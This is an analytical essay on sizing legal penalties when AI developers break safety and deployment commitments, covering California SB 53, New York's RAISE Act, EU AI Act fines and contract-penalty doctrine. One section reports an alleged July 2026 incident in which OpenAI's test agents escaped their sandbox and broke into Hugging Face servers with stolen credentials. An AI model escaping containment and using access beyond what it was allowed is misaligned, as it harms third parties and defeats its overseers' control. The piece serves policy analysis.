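# Sizing penalties for broken AI deployment commitments

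## What AI deployment commitments are and what breaking one costs today

An AI deployment commitment is a company's promise about how it will test, release, use or monitor an AI system. Such promises are made by developers of large AI models and by deployers, the companies that build those models into their own products. A developer may promise to have outside experts examine a model before release, to withhold any model with certain dangerous abilities, or to have its staff watch for misuse after release. Some promises appear in contracts, some in safety policies on a company's website, and some in undertakings to a regulator.

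When a company breaks an AI deployment commitment, the usual legal starting point is compensation, which means the company pays for the measurable harm (the loss that a court or regulator can prove and put a figure on). A supra-compensatory penalty is any larger payment. Lawyers and economists have long debated when such a penalty makes sense and how large it should be, mostly for ordinary contracts, accidents and price-fixing. Five positions matter for AI commitments. The first is that the company should pay only compensation. The second is that it should pay the harm divided by the chance of catching the breach, so a company caught one time in four would pay four times the harm. The third is to take away whatever the company gained, and the fourth is to set the fine as a share of turnover (the firm's total yearly sales, worldwide unless stated otherwise). The fifth is to charge for the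 risk the company imposed on others, whether or not any harm followed.

Penalties under current law are inconsistent. In December 2026, a large developer that released a model before finishing a promised safety test would face at most $1 million per violation under California's AI safety statute, while the maximum penalty under the European Union's AI Act could be hundreds of millions of euros.

### Contracts, published frameworks and binding undertakings

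A contract term binds a company because the company agreed to it, and usually only the other party can enforce it. A developer might promise a bank, for instance, that it will not move the bank to a new model without notice. Most such contracts are private, and the best public example is an agreement with a state official. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared the 2025 restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He signed a binding agreement with the company, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The agreement requires security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. It is quite different from a sales contract, but it also binds OpenAI because the company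 agreed to it.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, and a developer that ignored its own framework risked little beyond bad publicity. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

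Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers, and its review before a release. The law sets no standard for any of them. The company only has to explain whether and how it deals with each one, but it then has to do what it wrote. So skipping an outside test breaks California law only if the developer's framework promised one.

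New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same structure as California's SB 53, as Gluck shows clause by clause in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In Europe, a regulator can make an AI company's commitments legally binding. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of that article of the AI Act as of July 2026, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured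 dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models) offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

The consequences for a provider that then breaks its commitments are less clear. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, sets the procedural rules. Article 6(2) lets the Commission reopen a closed case when a provider does not respect binding commitments, but any fine must still be based on Article 101 of the AI Act. That article's list of finable conduct, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article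 93" but does not mention commitments by name. It is therefore unsettled whether breaking a commitment is itself finable. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is such a measure, and Article 6(2) of the regulation gives this reading slight support by referring to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. Or it could reopen the case and fine the provider for the original infringement.

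Several other rules in the regulation affect the odds that a breach ends in a fine:

- When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.
- In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, up to keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding of infringement.
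- It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For a continuing breach the clock starts when the breach stops. Steps in an investigation restart the clock, with an outer limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

### The maximum penalties

Both American statutes carry much smaller penalties than their sponsors proposed or, in New York's case, than the legislature first passed. The California committee lists the reduction from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opposition. In New York, an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The ceiling for a first violation is $1 million instead of $10 million, and for each later one it is $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's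 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Under California's current wording, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) rules out private lawsuits under the Act and carries a note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, New York has enacted its penalties, but they do not yet apply.

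The AI Act sets out its fines in two articles. Article 99 covers companies that make, sell or use AI systems. The law firms Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), and CMS summarize its amounts. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models.

| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework; failing to publish a required document or report an incident; false or misleading statements | $1 million per violation | In force | Public.Law |
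| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same breaches | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force | CMS |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Most other obligations | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force for duties that already apply | Orrick |
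| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force | Orrick |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | ai-act-law.eu |

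For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. These are ceilings, and the actual fine depends on the facts of the breach. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. Amendments in July 2026 added a similar rule for "small mid-caps", the next size up, on the two smaller tiers of fines (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

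No authority appears to have fined anyone under the AI Act by early December 2026. National penalties have been possible since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its announcement that day, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers but mentions no fine or binding commitment.

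### The Hugging Face case

The first serious test of what a broken safety promise costs came in California, but it did not rely on SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

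SB 53 did not require that disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, again relaying Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement provisions. The law's definitions largely explain why. According to the committee's analysis, loss of control over a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. Deception by a model can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A two-day break-in at another company, with no injuries, is hard to fit under any of these definitions. The committee also reported that one of the bill's late changes narrowed some incident categories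 to events that actually cause harm.

The duty to follow one's own framework is wider, because a company can break it without an incident. But the frameworks concern catastrophic risk, and a breach would have cost OpenAI at most $1 million per violation. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It also asked for a duty to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.

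California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. They are the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which courts have traditionally applied to things like pollution and blocked roads.

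As Bonta presents it, the case is mostly about promises. He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled the public by saying it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

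These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes their thrust. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The remedies matter most for the size of penalties. Bonta wants civil penalties, a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he calls risky. Surrendering profits is a gain-based sanction, meaning the payment depends on what OpenAI made, not on what Hugging Face lost. SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for one.

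### What counts as one violation

The total penalty allowed under a "per violation" maximum depends on how violations are counted. If a developer releases a model 90 days before a promised test ends, that might be one violation, because there was one release, or 90, one for each day the model was on the market before the test ended. A prosecutor could also count each sentence of the framework that the developer broke, or each public statement that the developer was following it. California's penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations, and requires only that the amount depend on the severity of the violation.

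Legislatures can specify how to count violations. One New York statute on the sale of goods, in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law*, makes each item a violation and each further day a separate one, then limits the total. The RAISE Act also has a daily penalty, but Gluck notes that it is $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates without filing a required disclosure statement. A defence lawyer would argue that, since the legislature wrote a daily penalty for a missing statement and none for breaking a framework, the natural reading is that penalties for a broken framework do not add up day by day.

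The number of violations also matters in the suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai* sought civil penalties from the carmaker under the unfair competition law "for each act of unfair competition". If a court treats every misleading safety statement as a separate act, small penalties can add up to a large total. The number of violations has less effect under the AI Act, because its ceilings are shares of turnover.

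### When breaking a promise pays

Four quantities are enough to compare the penalties:

- *H* is the measurable harm from the breach.
- *G* is what the company gains by breaking the promise.
- *p* is the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and actually penalises the company. If half of all breaches come to light and half of those end in a penalty, *p* is 25%.
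- *F* is the penalty the company pays if that happens.

A company that keeps its promise gains nothing extra and pays nothing. A company that breaks it ends up with *G* − *F* if the authorities penalise it, which happens with probability *p*, and with *G* if they do not. On average it gets

*p*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pF*.

The expected penalty is *pF*. A company that weighs only money, and cares about average outcomes and not their spread, breaks its promise whenever *G* is greater than *pF*. The harm to other people, *H*, affects such a company's choice only if the law makes *F* depend on it. This condition isolates the penalty's effect. Real companies also worry about their reputation, their staff and their standing with governments, so it overstates how readily they would break a promise.

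In an invented example, a large developer with a turnover of €20 billion has promised, in its published framework and in its contracts with business customers, that outside testers will finish examining each new model before release. A rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its model before the testers finish. The measurable harm, *H*, is €40 million, the gain from launching early, *G*, is €180 million, and *p* is 25%. A small developer with a turnover of €50 million makes the same promise and breaks it in the same way. *H* and *p* are the same, but *G* is only €5 million.

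Under California's maximum, treating a dollar as equal to a euro for simplicity, *F* is $1 million if the court counts one violation. The expected penalty is 25% of that, or $250,000, and the large developer's gain is 720 times as much. If the court counts each of 90 days as a violation, the maximum rises to $90 million and the expected penalty to $22.5 million, an eighth of the gain. The expected statutory penalty would exceed the gain only if the court found more than 720 violations and imposed the maximum for each. New York's higher rate for repeat violations would reduce the number needed to 241, if "subsequent" violations can include ones from the same release, which the law's text leaves unclear. These figures exclude any damages that customers might win.

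The small developer's turnover is far below $500 million, so it is not a "large frontier developer", and the penalty clauses in California and New York do not apply to it. Its maximum penalty under either statute is zero for breaking the same promise and causing the same €40 million of harm.

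## The case for compensation only, and the contract rule against penalties

A customer with a contract can sue a developer of any size, so small developers that fall outside the Californian and New York statutes can still owe damages. Standen's *The Fallacy of Full Compensation* quotes the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a widely followed summary of American contract law, which gives compensation as the traditional goal of contract remedies, not "compulsion of the promisor to perform". In Standen's terms, damages "price" a harm, while remedies such as injunctions "prohibit" it. A developer can therefore profit by deliberately breaking its promise and paying damages, and some economists think the law is right to allow this.

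### Efficient breach

Suppose that in the early-release example one customer, a bank, bears the whole €40 million of harm. The large developer compensates the bank out of its €180 million gain and keeps €140 million. The bank ends up where it would have been if the developer had waited, so nobody is worse off. Economists call this an efficient breach, and a law that stopped it would prevent a net gain of €140 million.

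Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, gave a smaller version in *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Suppose a breach costs the victim $12,000 and earns the party that breaks the contract an extra $20,000. If that party only has to compensate the victim, it will break the contract and still be $8,000 better off. If the contract instead sets a $25,000 penalty, the penalty exceeds the extra profit, so the breach doesn't happen and nobody gets the $8,000.

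Compensation also stops breaches that do more harm than good. The small developer gains only €5 million from an early release, so it would lose €35 million after paying the bank and has good reason to wait for the testers. Craswell's *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* gives the example of a seller who has promised a widget to a buyer who values it at $250. If the seller must pay that buyer $250 for failing to deliver, she will sell to a newcomer who values the widget at $300, but not to one who values it at $150.

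A court applying this rule needs to know what the bank lost but not what the developer gained, which the developer knows best and may prefer to hide. The court can leave the comparison of gain and loss to the developer, which pays for the loss and keeps whatever gain remains.

A compensation-only rule also lets developers break promises that have stopped being useful. A developer might promise three months of outside testing and find after two that the remaining tests repeat earlier work, or its customers might urgently want a security fix that only the new model has. The developer would still wait if it faced a heavy penalty. If it owed only compensation, it would release the model and pay for any losses the early release caused, though there may be none. A customer that wants stronger protection can ask for it and pay a higher price for the service.

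This argument works only if the payment matches the real loss. Craswell points out that the efficient payment is what performance was worth to that particular customer, even if its market value is much lower. If the bank loses €60 million but can prove only €40 million, a developer with €50 million to gain will break its promise, leaving the two of them €10 million worse off overall.

The argument also assumes that the developer pays every time it breaks its promise. If the detection probability is 25%, the expected payment to the bank falls from €40 million to €10 million, so a developer would break its promise for any gain above €10 million. The small developer, with €5 million to gain, would still keep its promise. The multiplier principle is meant to correct for this by dividing the harm by the detection probability.

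### How courts police agreed sums

The bank could avoid having to prove its loss by writing into the contract a sum payable on breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages. If the sum is too high, courts in England, the United States and Australia treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Worthington notes in *The Death of Penalties in Two Legal Cultures?* that this is so even if the parties fully agreed to the term.

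Judges have often admitted that they don't know what justifies the rule against penalties. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015), Lords Neuberger and Sumption traced it to bonds in which a person promised to pay a large sum unless he did what he had undertaken to do. By the early sixteenth century, people were using these bonds to claim far more than they had lost. Courts of equity, which could relieve people from harsh legal rights, began to limit bondholders to their real losses, and Parliament extended this approach in 1696 and 1705. Once the bonds fell out of use, judges applied the rule to ordinary damages clauses.

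*Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co v New Garage and Motor Co* (1915) was the leading English case for a century. A dealer had agreed to pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Dunlop could hardly prove what one discounted tyre cost it, since the harm was to its whole system of resale prices, and the House of Lords enforced the clause. Lord Dunedin set out four tests that later judges treated almost as a code. A sum was a penalty if it was extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach. It was also a penalty if the breach was only a failure to pay money and the sum was larger than the amount owed. It was presumed to be a penalty if the same amount was due for serious and trivial breaches alike. Difficulty in estimating the loss did not make a sum a penalty, and could even be a reason to fix one in advance.

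The Supreme Court replaced this approach in 2015. Mr Makdessi had sold control of the largest advertising group in the Middle East, for payments of up to $147.5 million, and had promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price and might have to sell his remaining shares without payment for goodwill. He broke it, and the clauses would have cost him more than $44 million, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The court upheld them, although the sum had no relationship to the loss. According to the court's summary, *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), the test is whether the clause imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. Cavendish, the buyer, had such an interest because the value of the business depended on Mr Makdessi's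 loyalty.

In the companion case, the car park operator ParkingEye charged Mr Beavis £85 for overstaying a free two-hour limit at a retail car park by almost an hour. ParkingEye lost nothing from the overstay. The court still enforced the charge by six to one, because ParkingEye and the landowner had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for shoppers and in funding the scheme.

England's commercial judges have since applied the same test to much larger sums. The airline VietJet stopped paying rent on four Airbus aircraft, and its leases required it to return them and pay termination sums of about $165 million. In the High Court case *FW Aviation (Holdings) 1 Limited v VietJet Aviation Joint Stock Company* (2025), VietJet argued that where a party's only interest is money, the sum must still be a genuine estimate of its loss. Mr Justice Picken disagreed, because almost any interest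 can be put in money terms, and he held VietJet to the leases. He also held that the party attacking the clause bears the burden of proof. Dechert's *Penalty Shootout* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, puts the total above $180 million, which probably includes a separate claim for $16.7 million in rent. Even with a fixed sum, the dispute led to a further trial over indemnities in the same leases, described in Fountain Court Chambers' *Commercial Court hands down judgment in third trial in FWA v VietJet* (2026).

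American law is stricter. Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, allows an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving loss, and the difficulty of getting another adequate remedy. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second)* applies nearly the same test to contracts generally. Access to an AI model over the internet is closer to a service than to goods, so the *Restatement* is probably the better guide for most AI commitments. Neither test includes deterrence as a reason for a higher sum.

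*Lake River* shows how strict the rule against penalties can be. Carborundum, which made an abrasive powder used in steelmaking, promised to send at least 22,500 tons to Lake River for bagging. It sent only 12,000 tons after demand for steel collapsed, and under the contract it owed $241,000 for the shortfall. The Seventh Circuit refused to enforce the clause because Lake River would collect the full price of bagging the missing tons without the cost of doing it. On the court's estimates, Lake River would have made $107,000 if Carborundum had kept its promise and $19,000 after the breach without any damages. Its loss was therefore about $88,000, and the clause gave it 2.7 times that. The court also worked through a breach on the first day and a breach near the end, and in both cases the ratio of the payment to the loss is about the same.

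In England the rule against penalties applies only to payments triggered by a breach of contract, but in *Andrews v ANZ* (2012), a case about bank fees, the High Court of Australia held that it can also apply to payments triggered by other events. In *Paciocco v ANZ* (2016) the same court upheld credit card late-payment fees of A$35, later A$20. The customers' expert put the bank's direct cost at a few dollars, but the majority also counted the bank's wider interests, including the cost of providing for bad debts and holding capital against them.

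French and German judges can reduce an agreed penalty without striking out the clause. Article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code lets a judge reduce a "manifestly excessive" penalty, or raise a derisory one, even if neither side asks, and the parties cannot contract out of this power. The judge compares the penalty with the harm the victim actually suffered and will not reduce it below that amount. Under section 343 of the German Civil Code, a court may reduce a disproportionate penalty at the debtor's request, and must weigh every legitimate interest of the creditor, not just financial ones.

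But section 348 of the German Commercial Code denies that protection to merchants who promise a penalty in the course of business. They can rely only on the general duty of good faith, which helps in extreme cases. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice cut a penalty of more than €53 million over sales of children's heat cushions to €200,000. It suggested that a court relying on good faith should reduce a penalty only to about twice the reasonable amount.

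### A €160 million clause in each system

Suppose the large developer's contract with the bank requires the developer to pay €160 million if it releases a model before the outside testers finish. The bank's actual loss is €40 million, so the payment is four times the loss.

| Legal system | What the court compares with €160 million | Likely result | What the bank gets if the developer's challenge succeeds |
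|---|---|---|---|
| England | The bank's legitimate interest in the testing, judged at the date of the contract | Enforced if the bank has a serious interest beyond compensation, or could have lost far more than €40 million; otherwise doubtful | The loss it can prove, €40 million |
| Australia | Much the same | Much the same, and calling the sum a fee may not avoid the rule | €40 million |
| United States | A reasonable forecast of the loss, or the actual loss | Refused, unless a forecast near €160 million was reasonable at the date of the contract | €40 million |
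| France | The harm the bank actually suffered | Probably reduced | Between €40 million and €160 million, as the judge decides |
| Germany, negotiated between businesses | A reasonable penalty | Probably enforced, since four times the loss may not be extreme enough for good faith to apply | A reduced sum, perhaps twice a reasonable penalty |

These are predictions about an invented clause, and the drafting could change several of them. A flat €160 million would be due whether the model came out one day early or 90, and American courts dislike clauses of that kind. A charge of about €1.8 million per day reaches the same total after 90 days and is more likely to be enforced, because it grows with the breach. Recording at signing how large the loss could be would also help. If a faulty model could have given bad advice to a million account holders, €160 million might look moderate even if the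 bank lost only €40 million.

An English contract could also avoid the penalty rule by giving the developer a choice between waiting for the testers and releasing early for a fee of €160 million. Releasing early would then not be a breach, and the English rule applies only to payments due on a breach. The UK Supreme Court upheld one of Mr Makdessi's clauses on a related ground, treating it as part of the price of his shares. Judges look at a clause's substance as well as its label, so the developer would need a real choice.

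The developer gained €180 million from the breach, so it would still be €20 million ahead if a court enforced the clause in full. With a 25% chance of paying, its expected cost is €40 million and its average profit from breach is €140 million. So even in England and Germany, where courts are most likely to enforce the clause, it would not make this developer keep its promise.

### Losses that courts cannot see, and promises nobody believes

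In 1977 the American law professors Charles Goetz and Robert Scott argued against the rule on penalties in the *Columbia Law Review*. They argued that courts award what a victim can prove, but people often value a promise for reasons that market prices don't reflect. They imagined a sports fan who charters a bus to a championship game. If the bus never arrives, a court might award little more than the fare, though missing the game would be a far greater loss to the fan. The bus company is well placed to insure him against that loss by agreeing to pay a large sum. A court that strikes out that sum replaces his own estimate of the loss with a worse one. Goetz and Scott would have enforced agreed sums unless one side had obtained them unfairly.

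This fits AI testing well, because the bank can produce invoices for the checks it redid but would struggle to value its lost confidence in the supplier, or the risk it ran for 90 days without knowing what the model could do. Standen quotes Goetz and Scott as noting that where nobody can find a monetary equivalent, courts commonly order full performance instead. For an early release, this would mean an order keeping the model off the market until the tests end, which is only useful if the bank hears of the plan before the release.

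Posner objected to the rule against penalties in the same opinion that struck down Lake River's clause. Penalty clauses "provide an earnest of performance", he wrote, because a company that agrees to pay heavily for a breach makes its promise easier to believe. Some worthwhile contracts may never come about without them. The parties can also weigh for themselves the danger of blocking an efficient breach, and he thought it odd for judges to protect large corporations from their own bargains. He dismissed the argument that penalties push companies into bankruptcy, since the law does little else to stop businesses from taking risks. He applied the rule anyway because Illinois law bound him.

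How much a penalty clause adds to a developer's credibility depends on whether the developer can pay. €160 million is 0.8% of the large developer's annual turnover but more than three years' turnover for the small developer, whose promise therefore means little unless an insurer or a bank guarantees the payment. This is a problem because a new company with no record most needs to reassure its customers.

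A penalty need not block an efficient breach either. With a €200 million penalty, the large developer would not break its promise outright, but it could ask the bank for permission to release early, and any payment between €40 million and €180 million would leave both sides better off. Such a deal is fairly easy to reach with one customer and much harder with 200, since each could hold out for a larger share while the rival's launch date approaches. I expect having many customers to be the more common situation for a model sold to the public, which gives the case against very large penalties some force.

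The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann raised a more basic objection, that the same reasoning would justify "efficient theft", in which a thief takes a car, pays the owner its value and keeps the surplus. Craswell accepts that the incentive works the same way in both cases, but replies that economists are describing only one effect of damages, and that other effects may weigh against it. A sum that gives developers the right incentive to perform may be wrong for encouraging customers to take care, or for sharing risk. Compensation therefore has no special standing in economics, and the best sum could be higher or lower than that. This answers Friedmann, but it also means that the efficient breach argument cannot establish a rule of compensation only.

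### Harm to people outside the contract

The case for compensation only assumes that nobody is left worse off, and this is its weakest part when applied to AI commitments. Most of the people whom outside testing protects are not the developer's customers, so compensating a customer such as the bank does nothing for them. They might be people defrauded by a criminal using the untested model, or companies whose servers the model attacked. Hugging Face was in that position, since it was not a customer relying on a contractual promise of secure testing. Outsiders can sometimes sue for negligence, but they have to show that the developer was careless and that the missing test would have prevented their loss.

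In the example, early release is efficient only if the uncompensated harm to outsiders is below €140 million. If a criminal uses the model to steal €150 million from people who never dealt with the developer, the breach causes a net loss of €10 million, but the developer still keeps €140 million after paying the bank.

Part of the developer's €180 million gain from launching first is probably business that a rival would otherwise have won. Suppose that part is €150 million and that users are served equally well by either company. The breach then creates €30 million of new value, which is less than the €40 million it costs the bank. In Posner's example the extra profit is a gain to society, but in a race between developers much of it may not be.

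English law gives some support for the bank agreeing a larger sum to protect outsiders. Estates Gazette's *Supreme Court rejects car park charges appeal* quotes the judges as saying that ParkingEye ran its scheme for the shops, their customers and "the public at large". But the judges explained why this mattered to ParkingEye, which earned its income from the charges, and to the landowner, which let shops that needed parking. They said the charge could not be out of all proportion to those two parties' interests, so the public's benefit helped to explain the scheme but did not set the limit on the charge.

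The VietJet judgment helps a little more. According to Dechert, the termination sums were mainly meant to let FW Aviation compensate Japanese investors for lost tax advantages. A party can therefore set a sum based on other people's losses, at least when it has to cover them. A bank that must refund its customers after a fraud is in a similar position, but it would have more trouble justifying a sum based on harm to strangers it isn't responsible for.

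Public bodies have the strongest case for fixing a sum in advance. In *Clydebank Engineering*, which the House of Lords decided in the early 1900s, the Spanish government had ordered torpedo-boat destroyers under a contract that charged the shipbuilders £500 per week for each one delivered late. The shipbuilders argued that a warship earns nothing, so Spain had lost nothing, but the judges enforced the clause. A health service that buys an AI system, or a state official who signs an agreement with a developer, is responsible for protecting the public and could reasonably fix a sum on that basis.

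I think the answer under English law is therefore yes for a public body, and yes for a company to the extent that it is responsible for the outsiders or would itself suffer if they were harmed. Directing the payment to a fund for victims might also help show that the aim is protection rather than profit. German law supports the same answer for the penalties it lets courts reduce, since judges must look beyond the creditor's financial interests. American law offers much less support, because a court would look at the loss the bank could expect from the breach, and would count harm to outsiders only if the bank bore a cost from it.

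### What AI contracts actually provide

Clauses like the bank's seem to be rare. No public AI contract appears to fix a sum for releasing a model early or skipping a promised test. The clearest fixed sum connected with AI protects data, and it appears in the terms of the social network X. A user who breaks those terms owes $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a 24-hour period, once the total passes one million. The text is in *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas last verified the text in September 2026 and marks it as unique among the 352 platforms it compares. A company that collected a billion posts to train a model would owe about $15 million.

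X seems to have added the clause because it could not prove a loss. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, connects the clause to X's failed suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for its research. The court dismissed the case because the only damages X could identify came from what the group had published, not from the scraping. The clause would help X avoid that problem, and the amount owed grows with the number of posts, which should help in an American court. X describes the amount in its terms as a reasonable estimate and "not a penalty", but judges do not have to accept this.

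X's licence for businesses that buy its data has a different remedy. It bans using the data to train AI models, and X can audit the buyer's records and end the agreement immediately if the buyer breaks that restriction. X also caps what it may owe its own users at $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Limits like this are usual when an AI company makes the promise. Vendors typically exclude or cap indirect and consequential losses, according to *Contracting around AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Customers with bargaining power may get a "supercap", a multiple of the ordinary cap that applies to particular harms such as data breaches. The National Law Review describes this as a compromise between unlimited liability and a cap that is too low. Cloud providers commonly give service credits for downtime, which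 are discounts on the customer's bill. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) advises both sides to write AI risks into the liability and service-level terms rather than rely on a general disclaimer, which suggests that many contracts do rely on one. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, leave liability to the rest of the contract.

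Most of these remedies provide less than full compensation. If the bank pays the large developer €5 million a year and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the bank recovers €5 million of its €40 million loss. A supercap of three times the fees would raise this to €15 million. With a 25% detection probability, the expected cost of the early release is €1.25 million under the ordinary cap, compared with a gain of €180 million. Courts that would refuse to enforce a sum four times the loss will often enforce a sum one eighth of the loss, because the penalty rule applies only to sums that are too high.

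Some legal systems make an exception for deliberate breaches, and releasing a model before a promised test ends is usually deliberate. Section 276 of the German Civil Code does not let a company exclude liability for its own intentional breach in advance, so under German law the bank could claim the full €40 million. But in *Metropolitan Life v Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court read a contract's exception for "willful acts" as covering acts intended to harm the other side, not breaches a company commits for its own economic advantage. On that reading, the cap would still apply to the early release.

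## The case for dividing harm by the chance of detection

A developer that pays compensation for only one breach in four pays, on average, for a quarter of the harm it causes. The multiplier principle makes up the difference by raising the penalty in the cases that do end in one. It sets the expected penalty equal to the harm:

*pF* = *H*, so *F* = *H*/*p*.

In the early-release example, the harm is €40 million and the detection probability is 25%, so the penalty is €160 million, four times the harm. The developer has a 75% chance of paying nothing and a 25% chance of paying €160 million, so it pays €40 million on average. Its incentive is the same whether the bank or the state receives the money.

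When *F* is set at *H*/*p*, the condition for breaking a promise changes from *G* > *pF* to *G* > *H*, so a company that weighs only money breaks its promise only when it gains more than other people lose. It would make the same choice if it paid full compensation after every breach. The multiplier principle therefore still allows efficient breach and corrects only for the breaches that go unpunished.

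In the example, the multiplier raises the expected cost of the breach from €10 million to €40 million, so it changes the decision only of a developer whose gain lies between those figures. The small developer would have waited anyway, and the large one, with €180 million to gain, still releases early.

The result is different if the harm includes losses to outsiders. Suppose again that a criminal uses the untested model to steal €150 million from strangers, and that a court can trace the theft to the missing test. The harm is then €190 million and the penalty is €760 million. The expected penalty of €190 million exceeds the developer's gain, so the developer waits for the testers. But €760 million is 3.8% of the developer's turnover, and Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3%, or €600 million. The cap reduces the expected penalty to €150 million, which makes releasing early profitable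 again.

### From Bentham to punitive damages

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the basic argument in the eighteenth century, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He observed that an offender's profit is usually more certain than the punishment and arrives sooner, so the punishment has to be larger to make up for this. Economists then mostly neglected the subject until Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treated offenders as ordinary people weighing what they could gain against what they could lose, and asked which combination of policing and punishment does society the least damage.

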